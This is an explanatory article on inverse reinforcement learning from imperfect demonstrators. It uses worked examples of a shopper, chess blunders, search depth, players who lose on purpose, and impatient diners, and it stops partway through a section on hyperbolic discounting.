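# Inverse reinforcement learning from people who make mistakes

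## How a goal is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. The agent, or demonstrator, can be a person, an animal or a machine. An observer records its behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how much the agent values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer supplies the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL is useful when nobody can write the reward function down. For example, most people can scramble an egg or pick a pleasant route to work, but few could write a formula for what makes one egg or route better than another.

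Every IRL method makes an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goal. The simplest assumption is that the agent does so perfectly, but this gives odd results when the agent is human. For example, a chess player who blunders into checkmate appears to want to lose.

### A small decision problem

Researchers in the field describe behaviour as a Markov decision process, a decision problem in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. For example, a man leaves his office in the evening with an empty fridge at home. His *state* is where he is and what he is carrying. His possible *actions* are going to the shop and going straight home. A *transition* is a move from one state to the next, with its probability. If he goes to the shop, he finds it open three times in four. The *rewards* are −1 for the trouble of the detour, 8 for dinner if he gets home with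 food, and 1 for the extra time on the sofa if he goes straight home, which brings no later reward.

The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Here it is 0.5 per step, which discounts the future more than most people do but keeps the arithmetic simple. A *policy* is a rule that gives the man's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward he can expect from that state onwards. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards.

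Q(office, shop) = −1 + 0.5 × (¾ × 8 + ¼ × 0) = 2

Q(office, home) = 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

A man with these tastes who makes no mistakes goes to the shop. The observer sees him walk there and knows the streets and the opening hours. From this she must infer the −1, the 8 and the 1.

### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the task its standard form. The observer knows the states, actions and transitions, and she knows the agent's policy π. She looks for reward functions under which that policy is optimal, so that in every state no other action has a higher Q than the one the agent takes:

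π(s) ∈ argmaxₐ Q(s,a)

Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions that pass this test and gave three algorithms for choosing one. Two need the whole policy, while the third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is usually all that is available in practice.

Economists had already worked on a similar problem for sixty years. Revealed preference theory, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938, treats a consumer's purchases as evidence of underlying preferences, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as similar in spirit to IRL. The theory's central result is a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Under this theorem, a finite record of prices and purchases fits some utility function exactly when it satisfies a consistency condition that, roughly, rules out circular preferences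 (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, 2025). The resulting utility function only ranks the options, because any rescaling that keeps their order fits the same purchases, as *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) points out.

Copying recorded behaviour is easier than inferring the rewards behind it, and requires no theory of what the agent wants. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the usual argument for inferring the rewards anyway, which is that a reward function is generally the most compact and transferable description of a task and can be used to compute a new policy when the environment changes. If roadworks close the street to the shop, a program that copies the man's habits will still follow the blocked route, while one that plans with his rewards will find another street.

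*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning literatures, describes a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues with simulated four-legged robots. When two of the legs were disabled, a robot trained by imitation failed completely, while one trained on an inferred reward developed a new crawling gait. The survey also covers what may be the largest published use of IRL, at Google Maps, where fitting a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

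Mistakes by the demonstrator are another reason to infer the reward function instead of copying the policy. A perfect copy would repeat the mistakes, but an observer who recovers the right reward function can do better than the demonstrator.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even a perfect demonstrator's behaviour is consistent with many reward functions. If every reward is zero, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. The zero reward function is therefore consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this difficulty degeneracy. It also affects non-zero reward functions, because doubling all the rewards does not change which action is best.

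Some rival explanations are less trivial. Ramachandran and Amir draw a small network in which the agent keeps returning to one state, and from there it either stays or moves to one of two neighbouring states at random. The agent may like the state it returns to, or it may just as well like one of the neighbours and return only because that is how to get there.

A man with different rewards could behave just like the shopper. He gets 2 from the trip to the shop, whether it is open or shut, 1 from going straight home, and nothing from dinner. His Q values in the office are also 2 and 1, so the observer cannot tell him from the man who likes dinner, however many evenings she watches. If the shop closes for good, the trip is worth −1 to the man who likes dinner, so he goes home. The man who likes the trip still gets 2 from it, so he keeps walking to the shop.

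The double comes from a general recipe, which Ng and colleagues published in 1999 under the name potential-based reward shaping. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r by

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and E is the average over what that state might be. The new reward function leads to the same policy as the old one. (For the shopper, h is 8 for being at home with food and 0 everywhere else.) As Rawat and Rust stress, the guarantee holds only for the transitions under which the observer did her watching. This is awkward, because behaviour in changed circumstances was the main reason for wanting the reward function in the first place.

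Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use the term "feasible set" for all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. They note that under each of the three standard assumptions about how an agent's policy relates to its reward, this set has more than one member even when the observer knows the policy exactly. The observer therefore needs something besides that behaviour to choose among them. Ng and Russell suggested preferring reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives, which at least rules out a reward of zero everywhere. The observer could also watch the same agent in two sufficiently different environments, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this can determine the reward function up to an added constant.

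### Bayesian IRL, where competence comes in

Ramachandran and Amir proposed to stop looking for one answer. In their Bayesian version of IRL the observer keeps a probability for every candidate reward function R and updates it as she watches:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The last factor, the prior, is what she believed about the rewards before watching. She might expect most states to carry almost no reward, or a few goals to carry a great deal. A neutral prior is hard to choose. Lazzati and Metelli show that even treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally probable makes some policies more probable than others before the agent acts.

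The middle factor is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if R were what the agent wanted. Nobody can fill it in without a view of the agent's competence, since how probable an action is, given a goal, depends on how good the agent is at reaching goals. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward, that its policy does not change over time, and that better actions are exponentially more probable:

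P(a|s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s,a))

This is the Boltzmann model, named after a formula of the same form in physics. The assumption behind it is called Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality. The number β is the rationality parameter, which Ramachandran and Amir describe as how confident the observer is in the agent's ability to pick high-value actions.

The shopper's two actions, going to the shop and going home, are worth 2 and 1. At β = 1 he goes to the shop with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. At β = 3 the probability rises to 95%. At β = 0 he chooses either action with equal probability, and as β grows without limit he approaches the perfect agent of Ng and Russell. The model also makes a mistake less likely when it loses more value. If going to the shop were worth 4 and going home still 1, he would go to the shop with probability 95% even at β = 1.

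The observer can use the same model to infer the man's preferences from his choices. She starts out thinking it equally likely that he values the trip at 2 and the sofa at 1, or the reverse. One evening he goes straight home. How sure this should make her that he prefers the sofa depends on how competent she thinks he is. With β = 1 she should be 73% sure, and with β = 3 she should be 95% sure. If she assumes he never makes mistakes, she is certain, but if he then goes to the shop the next evening, neither hypothesis can explain both choices.

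Allowing for mistakes also rules out the zero reward. Under the Boltzmann model, a man who values nothing chooses at random, and 73 trips to the shop in a hundred evenings would be very unlikely if he chose at random. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the corresponding point about the closely related maximum entropy model, where a constant reward no longer fits every behaviour. The frequency of mistakes now gives information about the strength of the preference, but it reveals only β multiplied by the difference in Q. A careful man with a mild preference can therefore produce the same record as a careless man with a strong one. This is a small instance of the difficulty of separating an agent's planner from its reward, which is the subject of the poker player's case. The man who likes the trip also remains a possible explanation, because shaping shifts all the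 Q values in a state by the same amount.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One had learned by trial and error, with its learning rate set so that it never quite reached the best policy. The other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. With both demonstrators, the Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true reward function than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less of the true reward. Neither demonstrator made its mistakes according to the Boltzmann formula, so the formula evidently does not have to be exactly right to improve on assuming that the demonstrator is perfect. But both demonstrators were close to optimal by design, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works for people who are badly or persistently wrong.

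Economists call the same formula the multinomial logit model. In their interpretation, Rawat and Rust explain, the agent makes no mistakes. His choices look random only because he has reasons the observer cannot see, such as a sore knee or leftovers in the office fridge. Ramachandran and Amir instead treat this apparent randomness as error. An observer cannot tell from choice frequencies alone which interpretation is correct, and the difference matters considerably to anyone who hopes to correct a person's mistakes for him.

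### From single actions to whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to entire trajectories:

P(path) ∝ exp(total reward along the path)

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning describes each path by features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average features of the demonstrations. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that assumes nothing beyond those averages, in which a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Fitting the model means adjusting the weights until the paths it predicts have, on average, the same features as the demonstrated paths.

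The maximum entropy model and the action-by-action model make different predictions on a map with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. An agent who chooses at each junction according to the Boltzmann formula takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, only because of where the roads fork. Under the maximum entropy model, the agent takes each route a third of the time. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the best policy may not be the most probable one in the action-by-action model.

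"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" used GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. On 7,403 trips kept back for testing, the maximum entropy model's most probable route overlapped with the driver's route for 78.8% of the distance. The best version of the action-by-action model managed 77.7%, and predicting the fastest route managed 72.4%. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route prediction therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences, and only about one point came from modelling whole routes instead of individual actions. The test measured only prediction. The drivers' true preferences were unknown, and a model can predict a habitual detour perfectly while being wrong about whether the driver likes it.

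When outcomes depend on chance, the 2008 formula counts the world's randomness along with the agent's. Rawat and Rust note that this introduces a bias towards risk-seeking. Ziebart and colleagues fixed the problem in 2010 with a version that counts only the agent's randomness.

### Three kinds of imperfection

Real demonstrators make different kinds of mistakes, and the Boltzmann model suits only some of them. It was made for *random slips*, such as when the shopper is distracted and walks past the turning. These slips go in no particular direction, so they average out, and the observer finds the right preference after watching for enough evenings.

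A *systematic error* recurs in the same direction in the same circumstances. Suppose that whenever it rains the man wrongly expects a huge queue at the shop and goes home, then regrets it at dinner time. With β = 1 and the two hypotheses from before, each wet evening multiplies the odds that he prefers the sofa by about 2.7. After ten such evenings the odds are roughly 22,000 to 1 in favour of this wrong answer, and more data would make the observer still more confident in it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the general tendency of maximum-likelihood fitting to assign higher reward to whatever the demonstrator does often, even when an optimal agent would not do it.

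People also make mistakes because of *limits of knowledge or computation*. Suppose the shop has closed for refitting and the man sets out because he has not heard. An observer who knows about the closure, and assumes that he does too, will conclude that he likes the trip. Economists call her assumption rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The man may also handle one errand without trouble but plan six errands across town badly, because it is hard to work out the best order for finishing them before closing time. His mistakes then cluster in tasks that need long planning. The Boltzmann formula does not predict this pattern, because in it the probability of a mistake depends only on how much worse the result is.

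These kinds of mistake overlap, since a false belief that lasts for months produces errors as regular as those from a bias. They still need different corrections. A well-chosen β may be enough for slips, but correcting for a bias requires a description of it, and correcting for ignorance requires an account of what the agent believed. Kim and colleagues try to avoid describing the mistakes. Their method needs only an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward, and it keeps every reward function consistent with all the bounds. However, someone has to know the bounds, and a constant reward function is always consistent with them, so excluding it takes a further rule.

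## The chess player who makes a losing move

Chess is convenient for studying mistakes because nearly every player wants to win and a computer can tell which moves were bad. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses it to show what happens when an observer doesn't allow for error. The loser of a chess game made a mistake at some point, after which the opponent could force a win. A machine that watched this move and assumed perfect rationality "might well conclude that the human preferred to lose".

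Russell, who co-wrote the paper that gave IRL its standard form, argues in this essay for machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine would harm the chess player if it concluded from his losing move that he wanted to lose, and helped him do so. Russell attributes the mistake to limited computing power, since nobody can work out all of chess in their head, and concludes that the machine must take account of how people actually think. A small calculation shows roughly how much it would have to know.

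### The example in numbers

Suppose the player has two moves. Move A is safe, while move B wins a pawn but lets the opponent force checkmate a few moves later. The player chooses B. The observer has a chess program and knows about the mate. Before the move, she thought there was a 1% chance that he wanted to lose.

If she assumes perfect play, she becomes 100% sure that he is trying to lose, because a perfect player who wants to win never chooses B. Thirty sound moves earlier in the game don't change this, since a player who means to lose can still play well until then.

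Now suppose she uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If he wants to win, A is worth +1 to him and B is worth −1. If he wants to lose, the values are reversed. A player who wants to win then chooses B 12% of the time, and one who wants to lose chooses it 88% of the time. The second probability is about 7.4 (e²) times the first, so one blunder raises her suspicion that he wants to lose from 1% to 7%. Three blunders raise it to 80%.

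Each time the player avoids a similar mistake, the odds that he wants to lose fall by the same factor of 7.4, so the calculation correctly shows that a player who errs in three such positions out of forty wants to win. (This assumes that people who want to lose are as good at losing as others are at winning. The poker player example does not rely on this assumption.) The Boltzmann model therefore handles Russell's example as long as the player errs less than half the time. It fails on a trap that he falls into more than half the time, such as a checkmating pattern that a beginner has never learned.

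B looks like a free pawn to the beginner. If he wants to win, he values B at 1 and A at 0. If he wants to lose, he values B at −1, because he thinks it improves his position. A beginner who wants to win takes the pawn 73% of the time, and one who wants to lose takes it 27% of the time. The ratio of the second probability to the first is e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so the blunder is now evidence that he wants to win. The observer's probability that he wants to lose falls to 0.4% after one blunder and to 0.05% after three.

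The evidence changes direction because losing on purpose takes some skill. A player has to recognise a losing move before he can choose it for that reason, and a beginner who wanted to lose would leave the pawn alone. In general, each choice of B multiplies the odds that the player wants to lose by

exp(−β · Δ)

where Δ is how much better B looks than A to a player who wants to win. With the mate in view Δ is −2, and without it Δ is 1. The rationality parameter β affects only the strength of the evidence, while its direction depends on Δ. An observer who takes her values from a chess program therefore cannot correct the error by assuming a clumsier player. If she lowers β to 0.1, it takes 23 blunders instead of three to push her suspicion past 50%, but a beginner who keeps falling into the same trap will get it there.

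She usually does not know what the player can see. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that he can see mates of this kind. One blunder then raises her suspicion only to 1.3%, and three raise it to 1.8%. She mostly learns about what he can see. If he wants to win, three blunders make it more than 99% probable that he cannot see these mates. With these numbers, a single blunder raises her suspicion only if she already thought there was more than a 38% chance that he saw the mate.

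| What the observer assumes | Suspicion after one blunder | After three |
|---|---|---|
| The player never errs | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann player who sees the mate | 7% | 80% |
| Boltzmann player who cannot see it | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Either of these Boltzmann players, with equal probability | 1.3% | 1.8% |

### Search depth as a hidden variable

Working out the goal and the eyesight together is the idea behind the latent inference budget model, which Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, proposed. "Latent" means hidden, and the budget is the amount of thinking that the agent does before acting, for example how many moves ahead he looks. The observer never sees the budget, so she averages over the possibilities:

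P(action) = Σ_b P(b | player) × P(action | rewards, b)

Here b is the budget, and the last factor is the probability of the action if the agent pursues those rewards and stops thinking after b steps. Fitting the model means finding the rewards and the distribution of budgets that together make the recorded actions most probable.

Jacob and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a maze. An agent walks to a blue star when it is the only star, and to an orange star when both are easy to reach. When the way to the orange star is hard to find, the agent walks to the blue one again, although the orange star is still no further away. No fixed set of rewards makes all these routes optimal. The Boltzmann model also explains them poorly, because it doesn't account for how hard the better route is to find. An agent that can look only a few steps ahead would behave this way.

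The sum over budgets could take a lot of computation, since in principle the observer has to simulate the agent's thinking once for every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which produce a usable answer whenever they stop and improve it with each further step. A search that looks twenty moves ahead has already looked one, two and three moves ahead. The observer runs the search once and records which action the search would have chosen at each stage, which gives every term of the sum with no more computation than the last term needs.

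The first test used five simulated agents in a maze with five exits of different value. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and judged what lay beyond by a rule of thumb. On positions kept back for testing, the budget model correctly predicted 44% of their next steps, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that gave every agent a budget of 20. These conditions were ideal for the budget model, because the agents chose their steps by exactly the procedure it assumes. The Boltzmann model was bound to do worse, but the size of the gap is still informative, as is the fact that its fitted β did not differ significantly between the agent that looked one step ahead and the agent that looked twenty.

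The budget model recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues conclude from this that its remaining errors came entirely from the rewards it inferred. That is a little discouraging for IRL, because the observer had the right theory of the agent and very nearly the right budgets but still got the rewards partly wrong. However, some of the errors may have been due to chance, because the simulated agents chose with some randomness that no model could predict.

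With human data the gains were much smaller. In one task the model had to work out which of three colours a speaker was describing. When Jacob and colleagues fitted the budgets by player skill, the model was right 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. When they fitted the budgets by task difficulty, the model was right 82.7% of the time, against 83.5% for the Boltzmann version.

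In the chess experiment, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wants to win, rather than inferring the goal. They first trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves to estimate how good a position is and which moves people tend to play in it. They modeled the players' thinking as Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play more thoroughly than others, and defined the budget as the number of positions the search examined. They then kept the network fixed and fitted only the budgets, using about 75,000 moves labeled with the players' ratings and the time limits.

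Without any search, the network predicted 42.06% of the moves. A fixed budget of 100 positions raised this to 43.64%, and budgets fitted to players of different strength raised it to 44.17%. The main competitor, which reached 43.77%, was a version of the same search rather than a Boltzmann model. In that version, Jacob and colleagues fitted how strongly the search favours customary moves. The improvement of 0.4 percentage points over it is small. The fitted budgets are better evidence for the model, because they grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, although the method does not force them to.

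The experiment doesn't answer Russell's question, because its model assumes that players want to win and so cannot infer that one wants to lose. It would probably classify a player who lost on purpose as someone who hardly thinks. A proper test would have to estimate both the goal and the budget, using players whose intentions were known from another source.

### How deep people look

A real case of move B occurred in the 2008 world championship, when Vladimir Kramnik captured one of Viswanathan Anand's pawns with his knight. Kramnik had evidently calculated a line that left him a pawn ahead. But at the end of that line, Anand had a quiet knight move that made one of his own pawns unstoppable, and Kramnik resigned. *Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) reports how the chess program Stockfish evaluates the capture at different search depths. Depth is roughly the number of single moves the program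 looks ahead. Stockfish rates the capture as good from depth 9 to depth 14, and as an error at depth 15. An observer who scored the capture at full depth would count it as evidence that Kramnik wanted to lose.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, has spent years building statistical models of such decisions. One of his early ideas resembled the latent inference budget. It gave each player a personal distribution of search depths and drew a depth from it at random for each move. The model fitted badly. The fitting procedure got stuck at many different solutions, and the estimated depth often drifted towards zero however good the players were. Regan came to think that depth "is not primarily a human property" and that the position largely determines how far a player looks. His student Tamal Biswas explained Kramnik's mistake this way too. Nothing seemed wrong from depth 9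 to depth 14, so Kramnik was satisfied with his steady advantage and stopped looking. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for stopping at an option that seems good enough.

This is a serious objection to the chess model of Jacob and colleagues. Their model draws a new budget at every move, which also allows for players who replan as they go, but the draw doesn't depend on the position. Biswas measured how much the position matters. Some moves look poor until a deeper search shows that they are best. Players rated around 2700, a rating only about 45 people exceeded in 2015, found the best move 70% of the time when its value changed little with search depth, but only 30% of the time when its value rose steeply with depth.

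A chess program has to search deeper to expose the mistakes of stronger players. Biswas and Regan took the mistakes from more than 17,500 tournament games and measured the average search depth at which a program stops rating them above the best move. That depth was close to zero for novices and rose steadily with rating to just over 10 for the best players. It was also lower for moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time, than for moves 9 to 25.

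A chess program with a reduced search depth does not play like a weak human. The observer therefore cannot see a beginner's blunders as he saw them just by scoring moves at the depth typical of his rating instead of at full depth. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested 15 versions of Stockfish, limited to depths from 1 to 15, on games from the online platform Lichess. The versions predicted between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest version predicted best for players of almost every strength. Weak players evidently do something other than an accurate search that stops early.

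McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained neural networks, called Maia, to predict the human move directly. They made nine versions, each trained on 12 million games by players of similar rating, from 1100 to 1900. The versions predicted up to 53% of moves, and each did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Adding tree search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, whereas Jacob and colleagues found that search helped. The most likely explanation is that Jacob and colleagues' search keeps the final choice close to the moves people usually play, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about both results.

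Maia's successors each use a single model for all skill levels. *Maia-2* (2024) used 169 million games and takes the player's rating as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) used this model to collect more than a million positions where it predicts a blunder at the lowest skill setting but switches to the best move as the setting rises. The researchers selected the positions for this pattern, so their number does not indicate how common it is. In these positions, lack of skill is enough to explain a terrible move, without any change in what the player wants. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3 in May. Maia-3 learned from games played up to July 2025, resampled so that every skill level counted equally.

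These models copy behaviour, the alternative to IRL described in the previous section, and none of them contains a goal. An observer could still use one to supply the likelihood, by reading off how often an ordinary player of this rating would make this move in this position. But *Otter* (2026), which describes a similar model that also uses the clock and the earlier moves of the game, reports that its model and all earlier models of human chess underpredict blunders. Most players make sensible moves in most positions, so a model that learns to predict the most common move gives little weight to rare blunders. If the probabilities it assigns to blunders are also too low, an observer who relies on it will find honest mistakes more suspicious than she should.

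### Hard positions and weak players

How often honest players blunder depends more on the position than on the player. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied this in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), using endgames with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved all such positions, so what counts as an error is indisputable. A blunder is a move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. The data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 by strong tournament players.

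The best simple predictor was the share of the legal moves that are blunders. If a position has n legal moves, of which m are blunders, the following formula fits the error rates fairly well:

P(blunder) = m / (k·(n − m) + m)

Here k is how many times more likely a player is to choose a particular sound move than a particular blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. The formula is a Boltzmann model with two values, one for all sound moves and one for all blunders. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives an error rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. When nine tenths are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%.

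Anderson and colleagues found that raising the share of available moves that were blunders by 20 percentage points increased errors more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points, roughly the gap between a strong club player and a beginner. Players rated 2700 erred more often in the most dangerous positions than players rated 1200 did in fairly safe ones. The position also mattered most when a program predicted whether a player had blundered, on data in which half the players had. The program was right 75% of the time using features of the position, 55% using the players' ratings and 53% using the time left on the clock. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg obtained a similar result for whole games. Their neural network identified blunders 67.7% of the time when given only the board, and adding the ratings and the clock raised this only to 71.7%.

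So far this fits the Boltzmann model reasonably well. But Anderson and colleagues also looked at single positions that had occurred thousands of times, and in a few of them stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. A clever sacrifice cannot explain this, because in these positions the player could force a win and the worst possible result was a draw, so he gained nothing by giving the win away. No choice of β reproduces this pattern, since a higher β always means fewer errors. Perhaps the stronger players had learned a rule that is usually right but fails in those positions, though we cannot confirm this from the data. Whatever the cause, it is a systematic error in the sense of the previous section.

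Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, analysed 726,120 tournament positions and found that the average error, measured in fractions of a pawn, grows steadily as either side pulls ahead. One possible explanation is that players are being reasonable, because losing half a pawn hardly changes the result of a game that is already decided. A Boltzmann player who cares about his chances of winning would behave the same way. If this fully explained the pattern, a player facing a much stronger opponent would be most careful when he is about a pawn ahead, because his chances are even there. Regan and colleagues found that he is most careful when the position is level, just as he is against anyone else. This suggests a quirk of perception, in which people judge a difference relative to the size of the lead. Sloppy play in a lost position is therefore normal, and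 an observer can infer little from it about what the player wants.

Whether a move is a mistake depends on who has to play the next one. A chess program scores a move by assuming perfect play afterwards, and the Q value in standard IRL is based on the same assumption. A human may do better with a simpler move that is slightly worse in theory. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) used this idea to advise players. They trained a network on human games to estimate how well a player of a given strength will do from each position, and recommended the moves with the best prospects for that player. In simulations, this advice usually helped more than Stockfish's. In an experiment with 20 people and 600 games, it significantly improved the results of weak and intermediate players and did as well as Stockfish's advice for strong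 ones. An observer who scores moves with Stockfish will therefore record an error when a player sensibly avoids the theoretically best move because he expects to mishandle what comes next.

### Players who mean to lose

Some players want to lose. *What is a Sandbagger?*, a help page on Chess.com, describes people who lose games on purpose to lower their rating, often so that they can enter tournaments for weaker players and win the prizes. *The Swiss Gambit* (2023) covers tournaments that pair players with similar scores, where losing an early game brings easier opponents later. It also describes a badminton match at the 2012 Olympics that both teams were trying to lose, because the loser would meet a weaker team in the next round. Other players lose because someone has arranged the result. Zaksaite's legal study of cheating at chess treats match-fixing as one of the two main forms, along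 with secret help from a computer.

Most of these players do not value losing for its own sake. The tournament player wants to lose in round two and win in round nine. If an observer watches only the early game and infers that he likes to lose, her reward function fits that game perfectly but mispredicts the rest of the tournament. The man who walked to the shop because he liked the walk presents the same problem. To infer the player's goal correctly, she has to include the tournament in the decision problem.

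A player's intention to lose is occasionally obvious. *Cheating at Chess Not Again* (2022) reports that in September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, played one move and resigned without comment. A player who wants to hide that he is losing on purpose will make a plausible mistake instead. The observer then has to compare how probable his behaviour is if he means to lose with how probable it is for an honest player of his strength.

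Errors in easy positions are the most obvious sign that a player is losing on purpose. Suppose that a player who means to lose blunders half the time, whatever the position, and that honest amateurs follow the formula of Anderson and colleagues. In a position where one available move in ten is a blunder, an honest amateur blunders 0.7% of the time, so a single blunder raises a 1% suspicion to 41%. Where nine moves in ten are blunders, he blunders 38% of the time, and the suspicion rises only to 1.3%. The search depth needed to expose a mistake can also help distinguish deliberate errors from honest ones. A program had to search 15 levels deep to expose Kramnik's error, which is deep even for a player of his class. If a grandmaster's errors could be exposed at depth 2, like a novice's, they would need another explanation.

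People find it hard to judge by eye which positions are easy. Anderson and colleagues posted pairs of endgame positions on chess forums, with the players' ratings and clock times, and asked in which of the two White had blundered. The 720 participants were right 69% of the time, while a program that relied mainly on the share of blunders among the legal moves was right 79% of the time. The time a player spends on a move is also a poor guide to how careful he is. Players who thought longer blundered more often, even in the same position, presumably because they thought longer when they were confused. A player who is honestly struggling will therefore usually think for a long time before making a bad move.

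The larger difficulty is that the player can choose which position to blunder in. A strong player who wants to hide that he is losing on purpose will wait for a dangerous position and fall into a trap that catches many others of his rating. The observer's two probabilities are then almost equal, and she learns almost nothing from the blunder. Programs such as Maia might make this easier for him, since they predict natural mistakes and can therefore suggest them.

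He has less control over his opponent's mistakes. If the opponent leaves a piece undefended, he needs a reason not to take it, since a player who wants to win would. In the worked example, taking the pawn was evidence that the beginner wanted to win, so refusing it is evidence that he wants to lose, and each refusal multiplies the odds of that by e, or about 2.7. Five refusals would raise the probability from 1% to 60%. This applies only when a player of his rating would notice the free material and could take it safely, because strong players often decline a pawn for good reasons. He could also take the material and give it back later, but that requires another blunder, which gives the observer another chance to catch him.

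Gifts of this kind are fairly rare. Large mistakes made up about 4% of moves in the tournament games that Regan and colleagues studied, or one or two per player in a forty-move game. Collecting five clear refusals would therefore take several games, even if every gift were obvious.

The remaining clue is a break with the player's own past. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, developed a way to measure skill from the quality of a player's moves instead of from his results. In one version of the model, the probability of an inferior move is

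p = p₁ · exp(−(δ/s)^c)

where p₁ is the probability of the best move and δ is how much worse the inferior one is. If c is 1, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/s. The second parameter lets the model distinguish a player who makes many small errors from one who makes a few large ones. Lecture slides of the same title include claims of sandbagging among the things that such a measure could help to evaluate. They also give the reason for using moves: the fifty or so games that a player might play in a year are a small sample, but the 1,500 moves in them are a healthy one.

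One game is a very small sample. In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, Regan applies the method to the 1979 Montreal tournament, where Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place after playing 18 games each. The quality of Karpov's moves corresponds to a rating of 2625, give or take 155 points, and Tal's to 2730, give or take 185. If the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, as sampling errors usually do, the margin for a single game would be 650 to 800 points. That is about the gap between a grandmaster and a good club player, so a grandmaster who deliberately lost one game by playing like a strong amateur could plausibly blame a bad day.

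*Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* describes Regan's screening method, which gives every player a score with an expected value of 50 for his rating and a standard deviation of 5. Scores of 65 or more trigger an alert, which is meant to catch people who play suspiciously well. Someone who was losing on purpose would presumably score unusually low. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 13 honest players in every 10,000 would score 35 or less by chance, and illness, tiredness or drink would add more. A low score is therefore a reason to look at the player's other games, particularly at whether he tends to play badly when he has something to gain by losing.

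## The diner who gives in to temptation

The chess beginner takes the pawn because he cannot see the checkmate, but people also make mistakes they could foresee. A man may set out for a salad and come home with a doughnut, even though he knew where both shops were and how he would feel afterwards. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, asked how an observer could work out what such a person wants.

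The example is a small town drawn on a grid, with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the cafe, which leads past one of the doughnut branches, where she stops and eats a doughnut. This is a poor plan whether she wanted the cafe, which she never reached, or a doughnut, since the other branch was closer. Beth reaches the cafe, but by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shops. An observer who assumes perfect planning has to conclude that Beth enjoys the extra walk, and cannot explain Alice's choice.

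### Preferences that reverse as the moment approaches

Evans and colleagues explain both walks by *hyperbolic discounting*, a standard model of impatience in psychology and economics. A person who discounts hyperbolically multiplies the value of a reward that is d steps or days away by

1 / (1 + k·d)

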